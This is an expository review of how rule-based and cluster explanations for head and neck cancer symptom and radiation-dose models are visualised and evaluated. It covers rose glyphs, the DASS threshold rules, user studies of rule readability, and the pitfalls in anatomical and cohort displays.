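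The experts were sceptical of the new drawing at first because they were used to the network, whereas they quickly adopted a plain bar chart of how many patients had each symptom. The team introduced the drawing by visual scaffolding, building it up from a picture the experts already knew through small changes over many meetings. After a couple of sessions, the oncologists relied on the rose panel more than on any other view, and they ranked it highest in the final evaluation. This preference is encouraging, but these oncologists had months to learn the drawing and had helped to shape it, and an outside clinician would start without that experience.

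The glyph gives up exact comparison of values. A petal is a slice of a circle, and its area is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta r^2$$

where r is its length and θ its angle. If length is proportional to the rating, a petal for an average rating of 6 has four times the area of a petal for 3. A late petal also covers more area than an acute petal with the same rating, because its angle is larger. Someone who judges by area will therefore exaggerate differences between ratings and overestimate late symptoms relative to acute ones. Floricel and colleagues acknowledge that their bar timeline is better for comparing values. They designed the glyph for comparing the shapes of trajectories in a small space.

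It seems to do that job well. In an earlier version, a collaborator noticed that symptoms dropped after the first week of treatment, and the team traced the drop to an error in how it had prepared the data. During the evaluation, the experts saw that distress, sadness and mood problems peaked before treatment began.

Two other observations from the case studies are less secure. The evaluators liked the way the panel kept symptoms with similar trajectories together, and gave pain and mouth sores as an example. But the program positions acute symptoms by how many patients they share, without using the shapes of their trajectories. Pain and mouth sores may well have similar courses, but their position on the screen isn't evidence of it. (Positions on the late side don't even reflect shared patients.)

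The evaluators also noted that late dry mouth looked much worse in the panel than in the whole cohort. Some of this difference arises because the roses in the panel average only the patients who support the rules, and the patients who support a rule that predicts dry mouth all had it by definition. Their late petals would be longer than the cohort's even if the treatment made no difference.

### How fast and how accurately people read rules

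The best evidence on layout comes from a crowdsourced experiment, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021). It tested two properties of a drawing. Feature alignment gives each feature its own column, as in a matrix. Predicate encoding is how the drawing represents a condition, for example with the word "high" or with a coloured cell at the high end of a small scale.

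Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people in the United States and Britain and analysed the answers of 303. Each person saw one of four drawings of the same 18 rules, which used eight features and had up to three conditions each. Participants had to find predictions from conditions, such as the most common prediction for a person with high calcium, and conditions from predictions, such as the most common magnesium level among rules that predict high risk. People using the text list took about 40 seconds per answer on average.

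| Drawing | Time saved, conditions to prediction | Time saved, prediction to conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, with words | 18.4 s | 7.4 s |
| Aligned, with graphics | 19.4 s | 11.5 s |
| Aligned, with both | 18.6 s | 9.9 s |

Alignment alone nearly halved the time for the first kind of question. Graphics saved a further 4 seconds on the second kind but only 1 second on the first. Adding words to the graphics didn't help, although the researchers had expected the combination to be fastest. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the text list throughout, and confidence hardly changed.

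The experiment used rules from diabetes data but replaced the feature names with names of minerals. In a pilot with the real names, such as age and body mass index, people could answer from intuition without paying much attention to the drawing. Any test with oncologists faces the same problem, because a specialist who knows that mouth sores hurt can correctly answer a question about that rule without reading it. The experiment also left out support, confidence and lift, so it measured whether people could follow rules, not whether they could tell a strong rule from a weak one.

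In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the rules while keeping the layout fixed. They recruited 900 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants used sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

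Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra item in a rule's outcome added about two. After correcting for the number of tests, these effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Combinations of conditions had a larger and more consistent effect. Each further combination that people had to work out added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a combination was named and defined on a separate line than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied.

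The result on naming is surprising, because names shorten the rules. It is also a reason to be cautious about labels such as "cluster 1" in the *Roses Have Thorns* legend, although that legend lists the symptoms beside each label.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. People did make more mistakes when judging whether changing one observation would change the result than when predicting the result. Oncologists are likely to ask such "what if" questions, for example whether a patient would avoid dry mouth if the nausea went away, but they can't answer them with association rules.

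The *RuleMatrix* study used a complete interactive system but was far smaller. The system displayed a mimic rule set, which is a set of simple threshold rules fitted to reproduce the output of another model, here a neural network that predicts diabetes. Each cell of the matrix contains a small chart of the patients' values, with a grey box over the range the rule covers. Each row ends with the predicted class, its probability and the model's errors on matching patients.

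Ming and colleagues tested a matrix of rules with nine people aged 22 to 30, six of them graduate students in computer science. After 20 minutes of training and practice, the participants answered questions about which rule had the most support, where the model was most likely to be wrong, and what it would predict for a given patient. They gave 120 correct answers out of 126. The twelve tasks took nearly 15 minutes on average, so even these technically trained readers needed over a minute for each. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that a matrix is better than a list.

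Both errors made when participants matched a rule to a written description came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the text. This supports showing thresholds as positions on a scale, as *DASS Good* does for radiation doses. One participant also had trouble understanding that a patient must meet all the conditions in a row. The merged summaries in *Roses Have Thorns* are likely to cause more of this confusion because they don't make clear whether conditions are joined by "and" or "or".

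Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully validated the system with experts in fields such as health care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 evaluations of AI systems and named insufficient testing with target users as one of the field's main problems. They want studies to report how much participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI, because people with different knowledge need different explanations.

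Two recent experiments raise doubts about whether people should see rules at all. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) presented risk predictions for four realistic patients as the original rules, as a radar graph of the contributing factors, and as a plain list of those factors. Participants rated the rules as clearly harder to interpret than the graph or the list, and AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from other people's. However, these ratings are opinions about clarity, and a list of factors can seem clearer because it leaves out the thresholds and combinations that make up a rule.

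*Rules or Weights?* (2026) measured performance instead. Participants predicted a model's output, both with and without the explanation in view. The explanation was either rules or weights, which show how much each feature counts towards the prediction. On mushroom data, people were more accurate with rules than with weights while they could see them. On wine data, people who had learned from weights did better than those who had learned from rules once the explanation was gone. On both datasets, people who used rules performed significantly worse without them. An oncologist who studies a rule in a research meeting and sees the patient a week later will be working from memory, so the rule should be on the screen during the appointment too.

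## How can a threshold rule explain a group of patients?

The rules described so far link symptoms to other symptoms. The head and neck team also uses rules to describe groups that a clustering algorithm has already formed from patients with similar radiation doses. An oncologist who asks why a patient is in a group can learn from the algorithm only that the patient's doses are closer to that group than to the others. In DASS, the system behind *DASS Good*, Wentzel and colleagues therefore fit a mimic rule set to the finished group, with thresholds such as a dose to the tongue above 40 gray.

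The team chose thresholds because radiation oncologists already plan treatment with them. One published guideline, for example, limits the mean dose to the parotid glands (the largest salivary glands, in front of the ears) to 25 gray for one gland or 20 gray for both. Biostatisticians often explain a model with a regression, but the team found that clinicians seldom reason with regressions directly.

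### From doses to groups

The data come from 349 patients who had radiotherapy at MD Anderson for cancer of the middle throat. The part of an organ nearest the tumour receives a higher dose than the rest, so for each of 40 organs DASS stores the mean dose, the maximum dose, and the dose that reaches 5% of the organ, 10%, and so on up to 95%. That makes 21 numbers per organ and 840 per patient.

The model builders then choose a few organs and a range of these dose values for each symptom. For dry mouth, *Multi-organ spatial stratification of 3-D dose distributions improves risk prediction* (Wentzel, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023), the clinical follow-up to DASS, used eight dose values for each of the two parotid glands, the two submandibular glands (smaller salivary glands under the jaw) and the hard palate. Each patient was therefore represented by 40 numbers.

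The labels on these numbers could mislead a radiation oncologist. DASS writes V55 for the dose that reaches 55% of an organ, which radiotherapy usually writes as D55. V55 usually means the percentage of the organ that receives at least 55 gray. One rule in the follow-up requires "V55 > 34" for a throat muscle, meaning that at least 55% of the muscle received more than 34 gray. An oncologist who missed the definition would think that more than 34% of the muscle received at least 55 gray, a much higher dose to a smaller part. The team may also have confused the two notations. Its table of published limits lists the larynx limit as V50 above 27 gray, whereas the usual guideline limits the percentage of the larynx that receives 50 gray. The rules below use D for the dose that reaches a given share of an organ.

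DASS offers several clustering algorithms, and the team settled on a Bayesian Gaussian mixture model. This treats the patients as points from a few overlapping clouds, each densest at its centre and thinning outwards in a bell curve. With three clouds, the model's density for a patient with dose values x is

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

where π is a cloud's share of the patients, μ its centre and Σ its shape. The program adjusts all three to fit the data and assigns each patient to the cloud most likely to have produced those doses. The Bayesian version also starts from prior assumptions about these quantities, which usually makes the result less sensitive to the settings. The algorithm doesn't use symptoms at this stage. Afterwards, the team labels the cluster with the highest total of mean doses the high-dose group and checks whether its patients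 really had more severe symptoms.

The model assigns patients to groups using too many numbers for anyone to interpret. With 40 dose values, a full description of a single cloud takes 40 averages and 820 variances and covariances. The assignment also hides how uncertain each placement is. A patient with a 51% probability of belonging to the high-dose group counts the same as one with a 99% probability, and the rules have to reproduce both placements.

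### Searching for thresholds

The rule algorithm looks for the thresholds that remove the most uncertainty about who belongs to the cluster. It measures this with mutual information, also called information gain:

$$I(R;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid R)$$

$$H(C) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here C is whether a patient belongs to the cluster, R is whether the patient satisfies the rules, and p is the share of patients who belong. H(C) is the uncertainty before anyone applies the rules, and H(C | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The search has four steps:

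1. The program tries many thresholds on every dose value and calculates the information gain of each split.
2. It keeps the k best splits. The follow-up study kept 25.
3. It combines each of these with every split from a different organ, joining them with AND, and recalculates the gain.
4. It keeps the best combinations and repeats step 3 until no further split raises the gain.

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients are in the cluster, which gives an initial uncertainty of 0.97 bits. A threshold on the submandibular dose selects 50 patients, of whom 38 (76%) are in the cluster, leaving 0.80 bits of uncertainty. Of the other 50, only 2 (4%) are in the cluster, leaving 0.24 bits. The average of the two is 0.52 bits, so the gain is 0.45 bits. The program then adds a threshold on the parotid dose.

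| Rules | Patients selected | In the cluster | Precision | Recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High submandibular dose | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.45 bits |
| High submandibular dose AND high parotid dose | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 bits |

Precision is the share of selected patients who belong to the cluster, and recall is the share of the cluster that the rules select. The parotid threshold removes eight patients outside the cluster, which raises precision, and two inside it, which lowers recall. A condition joined by AND can only remove patients, so recall can never rise as the rule set grows.

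The search keeps the best k splits, not just the top one, because the best pair of thresholds may not include the best single threshold. Testing every pair would be slow. If the program tried 70 thresholds on each of the 840 dose values, it would have 58,800 splits and about 1.7 billion pairs from different organs. Extending only the best 25 splits cuts this to about 1.4 million pairs. Wentzel's 2025 dissertation, *Visual Computing Design for Explainable, Spatially-aware Machine Learning*, which includes the DASS work, lists two other ways to shorten the search: spacing the thresholds further apart and capping the number of rules in a set. The cap probably also keeps rule sets readable, since with so many candidates, some extra split will often raise the gain slightly by chance.

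### What the constraints are for

Wentzel and colleagues restricted the search so that its results would resemble the limits clinicians already use. Under this monotonicity constraint, the patients more likely to belong to the cluster must always be above the thresholds, or always below them. Oncologists expect more radiation to do more harm, so a rule that marked patients as high-risk between 30 and 50 gray but not above 50 would look like a mistake. An earlier prototype explained clusters with spline regression, which fits flexible curves, but the team abandoned it because the curves did not rise or fall steadily with dose.

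The algorithm may also use only one dose value per organ. The doses to 50% and 55% of the same gland are usually close, so a rule on each would make the explanation longer without adding much information. A single limit is also easier to use when planning treatment.

Finally, the user sets a minimum predictive value that each rule must reach on its own. An oncologist can then consider one organ at a time and ask whether its threshold makes sense. However, the search will miss a dose that matters only in combination with another.

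The algorithm joins rules only with AND, which is a further restriction, although the team doesn't list it as one. This suits dry mouth fairly well, because one salivary gland may partly compensate for another, and dryness may start only when both have failed. It doesn't suit a symptom that damage to either of two organs can cause. The parotid guideline quoted above contains an "or", so this algorithm could not have produced it.

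### The rule view

DASS draws each rule set as a row of swarm plots. A swarm plot shows each patient as a dot whose height gives their dose, with dots moved apart so they don't overlap. Patients in the cluster are shown in its colour and the rest in grey. A horizontal line marks the threshold.

With the invented rules above, the first plot would show all 100 patients by submandibular dose. The 50 above the line would continue to the next plot, which shows their parotid doses, and 40 of those would pass the second line. At the far right, DASS sorts patients by where they dropped out:

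| Group at the right edge | Coloured (in the cluster) | Grey (not in the cluster) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both rules | 36 | 4 false positives |
| Failed the parotid rule | 2 false negatives | 8 |
| Failed the submandibular rule | 2 false negatives | 48 |

The plots show an oncologist which patients the rules get wrong. A list of thresholds with a precision of 0.90 would not show this. In this cluster, two members failed only on the parotid dose, and the oncologist can check whether they missed the threshold by one gray or by twenty. Lines between the plots trace individual patients, one group at a time to limit clutter.

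A data scientist from outside the project liked this view best but objected to nudging the dots, because it makes their positions uncertain. This matters most near the threshold, where a small shift could put a patient's dot on the wrong side. Spreading the dots only sideways would avoid the problem, since horizontal position within a plot has no meaning.

### A muscle that stands in for its neighbours

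The team used the rule view at the start and end of a case study on swallowing. Severe late swallowing trouble affected 46 of the 349 patients.

The analysts first set the rule search to predict the symptom itself instead of a cluster. The best splits included high doses to the pharyngeal constrictors, three muscles stacked along the throat that squeeze food downwards. Clustering patients by the doses to these muscles gave a high-dose group of 35, with an odds ratio of 2.56 for severe swallowing trouble. (The odds are the number of patients with the symptom divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds inside the group by the odds outside it.) The ratio would probably be lower in new patients, because the team used the same patients' swallowing outcomes both to choose the muscles and to calculate the ratio.

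The analysts next looked for patients with severe trouble who were not in the group. Some of them had received high doses to the base of the tongue and the upper larynx. The team added the upper larynx and the oesophagus to the clustering, narrowed the range of dose values, and returned to the rule view to describe the new high-dose group. A single value, D55 to the inferior constrictor, was nearly enough to define it.

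The rule doesn't show that the lowest constrictor muscle causes the trouble, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. The clinicians pointed out that the three constrictors lie close together, so a high dose to the lowest one probably means a high dose to all of them. When several doses are closely correlated, the algorithm needs only one, and it selects whichever separates the groups slightly better in this cohort.

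Other versions of the swallowing model support the clinicians' reading. In the follow-up study, the rule for the high-dose group uses the inferior constrictor and the upper larynx. A version in the appendix to the DASS paper has four thresholds, for the upper larynx, the oesophagus and the other two constrictors. It omits the inferior constrictor, even though that muscle was one of the organs used to form the cluster. The clusters differ somewhat, but all of them group patients with high doses to the same region. If a planner lowered the dose to the inferior constrictor alone, the patient would no longer meet the one-muscle rule, but the neighbouring muscles might be at as much risk as before.

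The thresholds in the rules can vary, as the organs can. For dry mouth, the DASS appendix and the follow-up cluster patients on the same five organs and the same range of dose values, but their rules differ. For the submandibular gland on the side away from the tumour, the threshold is 23 gray to 55% of the gland in the appendix and 61 gray to 45% in the follow-up. Part of the difference may come from how each paper defines the two sides, since the follow-up defines them by which side received more radiation. But if most glands received either very little or nearly the full dose, almost any threshold in between would divide the patients the same way.

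This also weakens an inference the team drew from the swallowing case. The threshold for swallowing was higher than the one for dry mouth, which the team took as a possible sign that muscles tolerate more radiation than salivary glands. That may be true, but the thresholds were fitted to cluster membership, so they mark the boundary between two groups of treatment plans. The dose at which a muscle begins to fail could be well above or below them.

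### Faithful rules can predict poorly

Precision and recall in the rule view measure fidelity, or how closely the rules reproduce the cluster, not how well the rules predict symptoms. An example in the DASS paper shows both kinds of measure on one line: 196 patients selected, a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.91, and an "Out ROC" of 0.57.

The paper doesn't define "Out ROC", but its other figures show that it refers to the patients' outcome. ROC stands for a curve whose area, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the symptom above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5. In this cohort, 153 patients had severe dry mouth six months after treatment. If 98 of them were among the 196 selected, the results would be as follows:

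| | Severe dry mouth | No severe dry mouth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules satisfied | 98 | 98 | 196 |
| Rules not satisfied | 55 | 98 | 153 |
| Total | 153 | 196 | 349 |

The rules then find 98 of 153 patients with the symptom (64%) and correctly leave out 98 of 196 without it (50%). For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of these two shares, which is 0.57. The same counts reproduce the "Out F1" of 0.562 printed next to it, a score that combines precision and recall for the outcome. So the two measures on that line assess different things. The rules identify the high-dose group almost perfectly, but half of the patients they select never develop severe dry mouth, compared with 64% of those they leave out.

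The follow-up study has the same gap for all four symptoms. Its AUCs come from cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

| Symptom | Rules for the high-dose group (gray) | Precision | Recall | AUC for severe symptom: rules | AUC: original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth | far-side submandibular D45 > 61, far-side parotid D45 > 0 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
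| Swallowing | inferior constrictor D50 > 40, upper larynx D60 > 46 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Mucus | far-side submandibular D50 > 48, far-side parotid D45 > 0 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Voice | inferior constrictor D55 > 34, larynx maximum > 66 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The rules perform weakly mostly because of the clusters. Even a rule that reproduced the dry-mouth cluster perfectly would score only 0.60, because radiation dose leaves much of the variation in symptoms unexplained. Wentzel and colleagues acknowledge that overall performance remains relatively low.

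The wording of the follow-up makes the two measures easy to confuse. In a discussion of severe dry mouth, it reports that the two rules had a "sensitivity and specificity" of 0.89 and 0.98, but these are the recall and precision for cluster membership. In medicine, sensitivity and specificity normally describe how well a test detects a condition, so an oncologist would reasonably think the rules correctly clear 98% of patients who won't get severe dry mouth. The paper then immediately suggests which glands treatment planners should spare.

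Rules that closely match a model don't always predict outcomes well, and rules can also predict better than the model they are supposed to explain. The DASS appendix includes a comparison cluster for severe choking, built without the interactive system. Its high-dose group contained none of the patients with severe choking, and its AUC was 0.36, worse than chance. The rules meant to simplify it selected 79% of those patients and had an AUC of 0.66. Fewer than 20 patients had the symptom, so neither AUC is reliable. But rules that select most of the choking patients can't closely describe a group that contains none of them, so the higher AUC doesn't mean the explanation succeeded.

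An interface could prevent much of this confusion by labelling the numbers in words, for example "matches the cluster for 93% of patients" and "half of the selected patients had severe dry mouth, against 36% of the others".

### Mimic rules or readable groups from the start

Some researchers think nobody should build a mimic for decisions like these. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining an opaque model perpetuates bad practice and that designers should use models people can understand in the first place. She reasons that if a mimic matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it doesn't match, it is wrong about some patients. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson define a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to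 understand, and they doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require one.

The criticism applies to the mixture model in DASS because, although the model isn't proprietary, a cluster in 40 dimensions is too complicated to read. The follow-up's precision and recall imply that its two dry-mouth rules don't match the cluster for about 24 of the 349 patients. About 21 are in the high-dose group but don't satisfy the rules, and 3 satisfy the rules but aren't in the group. The rules don't explain to an oncologist why any of those 21 patients was high-risk.

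One defence of mimics is that they would let clinicians keep a more accurate model and still have something to read. Wentzel notes that clinicians often use scores with rounded coefficients, which are less accurate, and that more advanced methods have improved many clinical predictions but are hard to deploy because people can't interpret them. This defence is weak for DASS, since replacing the clusters with rules lowers AUC by at most 0.06, and not at all for mucus.

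Small cohorts are a better reason to cluster patients by dose first. Only 14 patients in the follow-up had severe voice problems, so a program that searched thousands of thresholds for the best predictors of those 14 would almost certainly find some that worked by chance. Clustering reduces this risk because it groups all 349 patients by dose, without using the symptom to draw the boundary. Some risk remains because the team used symptoms when choosing which organs to include.

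How the rules should be judged also depends on their use. A model builder who wants to know what the clustering algorithm has done needs rules that closely reproduce its clusters, and the rule view seems well suited to that. The follow-up is meant to give clinicians thresholds they can apply without access to the model. For those clinicians the thresholds are the model, so what matters is how well they predict symptoms, not how closely they match the clusters. Rudin's position seems right on this point.

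*Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* (2025) sorts clustering methods by whether they add interpretability before, during or after the clustering. DASS adds it afterward, as does *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024), which can attach rules to the output of any clustering algorithm. Cluster-Explorer first converts numbers into intervals, so it could in principle produce the "between 30 and 50 gray" rule that DASS does not allow. Its planned extensions include rules with "or", which would help with symptoms that have more than one possible source.

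Decision trees are a popular alternative, since each path through a tree is already a rule. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes IMM, a method that fits a tree to existing clusters so that each final branch contains the centre of exactly one cluster. It counts each patient who ends up on the wrong branch as a mistake in the explanation. In the invented example above, this gives 14 mistakes for the submandibular threshold alone and 8 for both thresholds, which is easier to explain to a clinician than 0.45 and 0.57 bits. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) takes Rudin's approach further by using trees to do the clustering, so there is no separate model to mimic. The head and neck team has also used decision trees to explain clusters based on the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes.

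Clustering may be the easiest place to follow Rudin's advice because a grouping, unlike a diagnosis, usually has no correct answer. If a threshold moves 24 patients from one dose group to another, the new groups are worse only if they predict symptoms less well or make less sense to clinicians.

Researchers could already use DASS to test whether the clusters are needed. In the swallowing case study, the team applied the rule search directly to the symptom but used the result only to choose organs. Neither paper compares rules fitted to the symptom with rules fitted to the cluster on patients that neither search had used. If the symptom rules did as well, the clusters would be unnecessary for clinical use. If they did worse, as they might with only 46 severe cases, that would be a good reason to cluster first and explain afterwards.

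## How do anatomy, patient records and layout help or mislead clinicians?

Radiation oncologists can judge a dose threshold partly because they know the organ and what lies next to it. Pictures of the anatomy should therefore help them, and in the head and neck team's experience they often did. But clinicians also misread several of these pictures, sometimes because the drawings looked familiar.

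### Seven ways to draw a group of patients

In *Explainable Spatial Clustering*, Wentzel, Canahuate and colleagues (2020) tried to explain groups of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in similar patterns. Doctors stage these cancers by the size and number of affected nodes, which leaves out much of the pattern. The team recorded where 582 MD Anderson patients had tumours, using nine connected regions on each side of the neck and a separate region behind the throat. An algorithm grouped the patients using only this information. The team hoped the groups would help predict who would need a feeding tube or get fluid in the lungs after treatment.

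The team could easily draw a single patient as a small network of dots, arranged like the lymph nodes on one side of the neck, with lines between neighbouring regions. A green outline surrounded the affected regions on the left side and a purple one those on the right. Blue marked the overlap, where both sides had disease.

Drawing a whole cluster was harder. The team first showed the patient closest to the cluster's centre as its representative, but this hid all the variation among the others. It then drew a "consensus graph", which outlined the regions affected in two thirds of the cluster's patients, but it was unclear from this why the algorithm had separated some clusters. A third version added squares for regions affected in at least one patient but fewer than two thirds.

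Outside clinicians and bioinformaticians misread the third version as showing only one patient from the cluster, and in one case as showing that all the patients in a cluster were identical. The mistake is understandable because the drawing used the same dots and outlines as the drawing of a single patient. The squares also covered such a wide range that, in a cluster of 100 patients, a region affected in 1 patient and a region affected in 66 would get the same square.

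The fourth version gave each side of the neck its own graph and showed step by step how drawings of single patients led to the consensus. The team placed these graphs in a dendrogram, a tree diagram of how small clusters merge into larger ones. The dendrogram suited the method's developers, who wanted to examine the clustering at different scales.

The team then had to explain the four final clusters to oncologists who would read about them in a journal. It got feedback from three more radiation oncologists and two bioinformaticians. Experts who had not helped develop the method had trouble with the network, so the team replaced it with a map of the neck. A decision tree identified which regions were enough to place a patient in each cluster, and the map showed those regions in colour.

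The clinicians found this fifth version intuitive, but they wrongly assumed that every patient in a cluster shared all the patterns on the map. A decision tree can have several routes to the same cluster, and the map combined them. If half of a cluster's patients had disease only in region 2 and the other half only in region 3, the map would colour both regions, although no patient had disease in both. The clinicians had little experience with decision trees, and a figure caption was too short to explain one.

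The map also showed the neck from the side, a view common in surgery, but radiation oncologists usually picture the neck from the front, with both sides visible. The sixth version therefore had two frontal maps for each cluster. The upper map coloured a region red if all patients had disease there, yellow if some did, and blue if none did. On the lower map, red marked regions where the decision tree tested for disease, and grey marked regions where it tested for the absence of disease. Red therefore had two meanings in the same figure. Clinicians liked this version better but had difficulty with the colours, and the upper map's three categories gave them too little detail.

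The final version was a frontal heat map, shaded from white to red by how many patients had disease in each region. Dark borders marked the regions most informative about cluster membership. Oncologists allow for symmetry when they compare patients, so one half of the map showed disease on one side of the neck and the other half showed disease on both sides. The halves did not represent the patient's left and right.

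The team added labels to explain this, but the paper describes the map inconsistently. The first half shows one-sided disease according to the text, but disease on at least one side according to the caption. If 40 of 100 patients have disease on only one side in a region and 30 have it on both, the first half would show 40% under the text's description and 70% under the caption's. The map also treats each region separately, so if 60% of patients have disease in region 2 and 60% in region 3, the share with disease in both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

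The heat map is probably the best of the seven for an outside oncologist. However, the paper doesn't report a test of how accurately people read it, or how many people made each of the earlier mistakes. Wentzel and colleagues drew five lessons from the work:

1. Build new pictures from spatial pictures the users already know.
2. Include details that fit what each group of users is trying to do.
3. Show outcomes and other clinical variables alongside the clusters.
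4. Design for static figures as well as interactive ones.
5. Use decision trees, and conditions based on the structure of the data, to explain how clusters differ.

A diagram based on a decision tree caused a misreading, but this doesn't contradict the advice on decision trees. The final version used the tree only to choose which regions to outline, so readers didn't have to follow its branches.

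### Starting from a picture the viewer knows

The organ map in DASS relies on visual scaffolding, which the team also used to introduce rose glyphs. An earlier system had drawn the organs in three dimensions, which made small but important ones, such as the salivary glands, hard to pick out. Clinicians train with image slices and flat anatomical drawings. Wentzel and colleagues therefore traced organs from several cross-sections, combined the tracings into a flat map of 45 organs, and adjusted the shapes so that none overlapped.

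The map shades each organ in red to show how doses varied among the patients in a cluster. The colour at the organ's edge represents the 20th-percentile dose, and the colour at its centre represents the 80th. If the edge represents 20 gray and the centre 50, a fifth of the patients received less than 20 gray and a fifth received more than 50.

This shading could easily mislead a radiation oncologist. In an ordinary treatment plan, colours within an organ show where the radiation went, so a dark centre would mean a high dose to the middle of the gland. On the DASS map, a dark centre means some patients received much higher doses than others. The paper doesn't report anyone making this mistake.

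In DASS, oncologists can use a tooltip to work out what the map's unfamiliar shading means. When they point to an organ, the tooltip shows its dose-volume histogram, a standard radiotherapy chart. The horizontal axis shows dose, and the height of the curve shows how much of the organ received at least that dose. If the curve is at 55% for a dose of 40 gray, then 55% of the organ received 40 gray or more, so D55 is 40 gray. The tooltip has curves for different percentiles of the cluster and highlights the value currently shown on the map.

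That only helps people who already know dose-volume histograms. Eight data scientists rated DASS from 1 to 5, and most ratings were 4 or 5. Five were junior data scientists from outside the project, who sometimes gave lower ratings, particularly to the organ map panel and a chart of symptoms over time. Wentzel and colleagues concluded from the comments that these raters lacked the collaborators' background in the methods behind both displays, which come from radiotherapy planning and clinical biostatistics.

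The opinions of five people are weak evidence, but the explanation fits the lymph-node study, where a view familiar to surgeons didn't suit radiation oncologists. Familiarity depends on the viewer, so designers need to know who will be looking at a picture. Some of the more senior raters said the team's spoken commentary had been extremely useful and wanted help buttons to provide it on demand, but an outside clinician would have neither the commentary nor the buttons.

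### One patient among many

Familiar charts can also fail when the data differ from those they were designed for. During the design of *THALIS*, clinicians suggested using tendril plots for symptoms. These plots come from clinical trials and show each patient as a thread that curls one way after an adverse event and the other way after an improvement. Floricel and colleagues tried them, but the plots were much less clear because the symptom records had far fewer time points and more varied treatments.

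The team designed "filament plots" instead. Each patient's line starts at the same point and runs from left to right, with a black line for the patient under discussion. The line slopes up when the symptom gets worse and down when it improves. Its angle from the horizontal is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\max}\,\Delta r}{2\,\Delta r_{\max}}$$

where Δr is the change in rating since the last questionnaire, Δr_max is 10, and θ_max is 135 degrees. A rise of 4 points therefore gives a slope of 27 degrees. Longer gaps between questionnaires get longer segments.

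Because the formula bases the line's angle only on change, a patient whose dry mouth stays at 1 and a patient whose dry mouth stays at 8 both get a flat line. The line's height can also mislead. If a patient's rating rises from 0 to 4 in one week and then falls back to 0 over a period drawn six times as long, the line climbs by about 0.45 units and then drops by 2.7, ending well below its starting point. A clinician who took height for severity would wrongly think the patient had improved overall. The formula also treats missing answers as no change, although the plot leaves out their dots.

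Another view in *THALIS* avoids these problems by using a grid with a row for each symptom and a column for each date. Each cell has a bar shaded to show the share of patients who gave a rating of 0, 1 to 5, 6 to 9, or 10. The bar's height shows how much of the cohort answered, and a marker shows the current patient's rating. A clinician can see how severe the symptom is, how unusual that rating is, and how many answers the comparison is based on. Next to the grid, a sketch of the head and neck highlights the affected areas, which the team included because patients tend to point to where their symptoms are.

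Other medical AI systems also compare one patient with a cohort. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and identified 12 recurring designs, including this comparison. It is useful because a predicted risk of 20% means little to a clinician who doesn't know whether most patients are at 5% or 40%.

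Sheng and colleagues also interviewed 12 health professionals, two of them in oncology. Five said that seeing the cohort was like seeing their own clinical experience and made them more confident in their judgement. Four, including three of the five who liked the design, warned that a badly chosen cohort could introduce bias. The warning applies to *THALIS*, where users can filter the cohort by treatment and tumour size. The same rating could look typical among patients who had chemotherapy and severe among those who did not.

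### When things shown together look like cause and effect

In the lymph-node study, clinicians often assumed that variables in the same figure directly caused one another. The designers had partly encouraged this, because one of their aims was to explain plausible causal links between the clusters and the side effects. They then added possible confounders, variables that could influence both, so that readers could consider other explanations.

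An invented example shows why this helps. In one cluster of 100 patients, the cancer has spread widely to the lymph nodes, and 30 patients need a feeding tube. In another cluster of 100 with limited spread, 15 patients need one.

| Patients who need a feeding tube | Wide spread | Limited spread |
|---|---|---|
| Large tumours | 28 of 80 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Small tumours | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
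| All patients | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

Among patients with tumours of the same size, the risk is the same in both clusters. Wide spread appears to double the risk because the first cluster has more large tumours.

The final lymph-node figure included a radar chart showing the percentage of patients in each cluster who had each side effect or belonged to certain existing staging categories. If 80% of patients in one cluster had large tumours and only 20% in the other did, a reader would have reason to doubt that lymph-node spread was responsible for the difference in side effects. The chart was not enough to settle the question, because it did not compare patients with similar tumours.

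DASS can make that comparison. The user selects possible confounders, and the system tests whether cluster membership is still associated with the symptom after adjusting for them. If the association isn't statistically significant, its bar turns grey. The test can only adjust for confounders that someone recorded and the user selected, and in a small group the bar for a real association can also turn grey.

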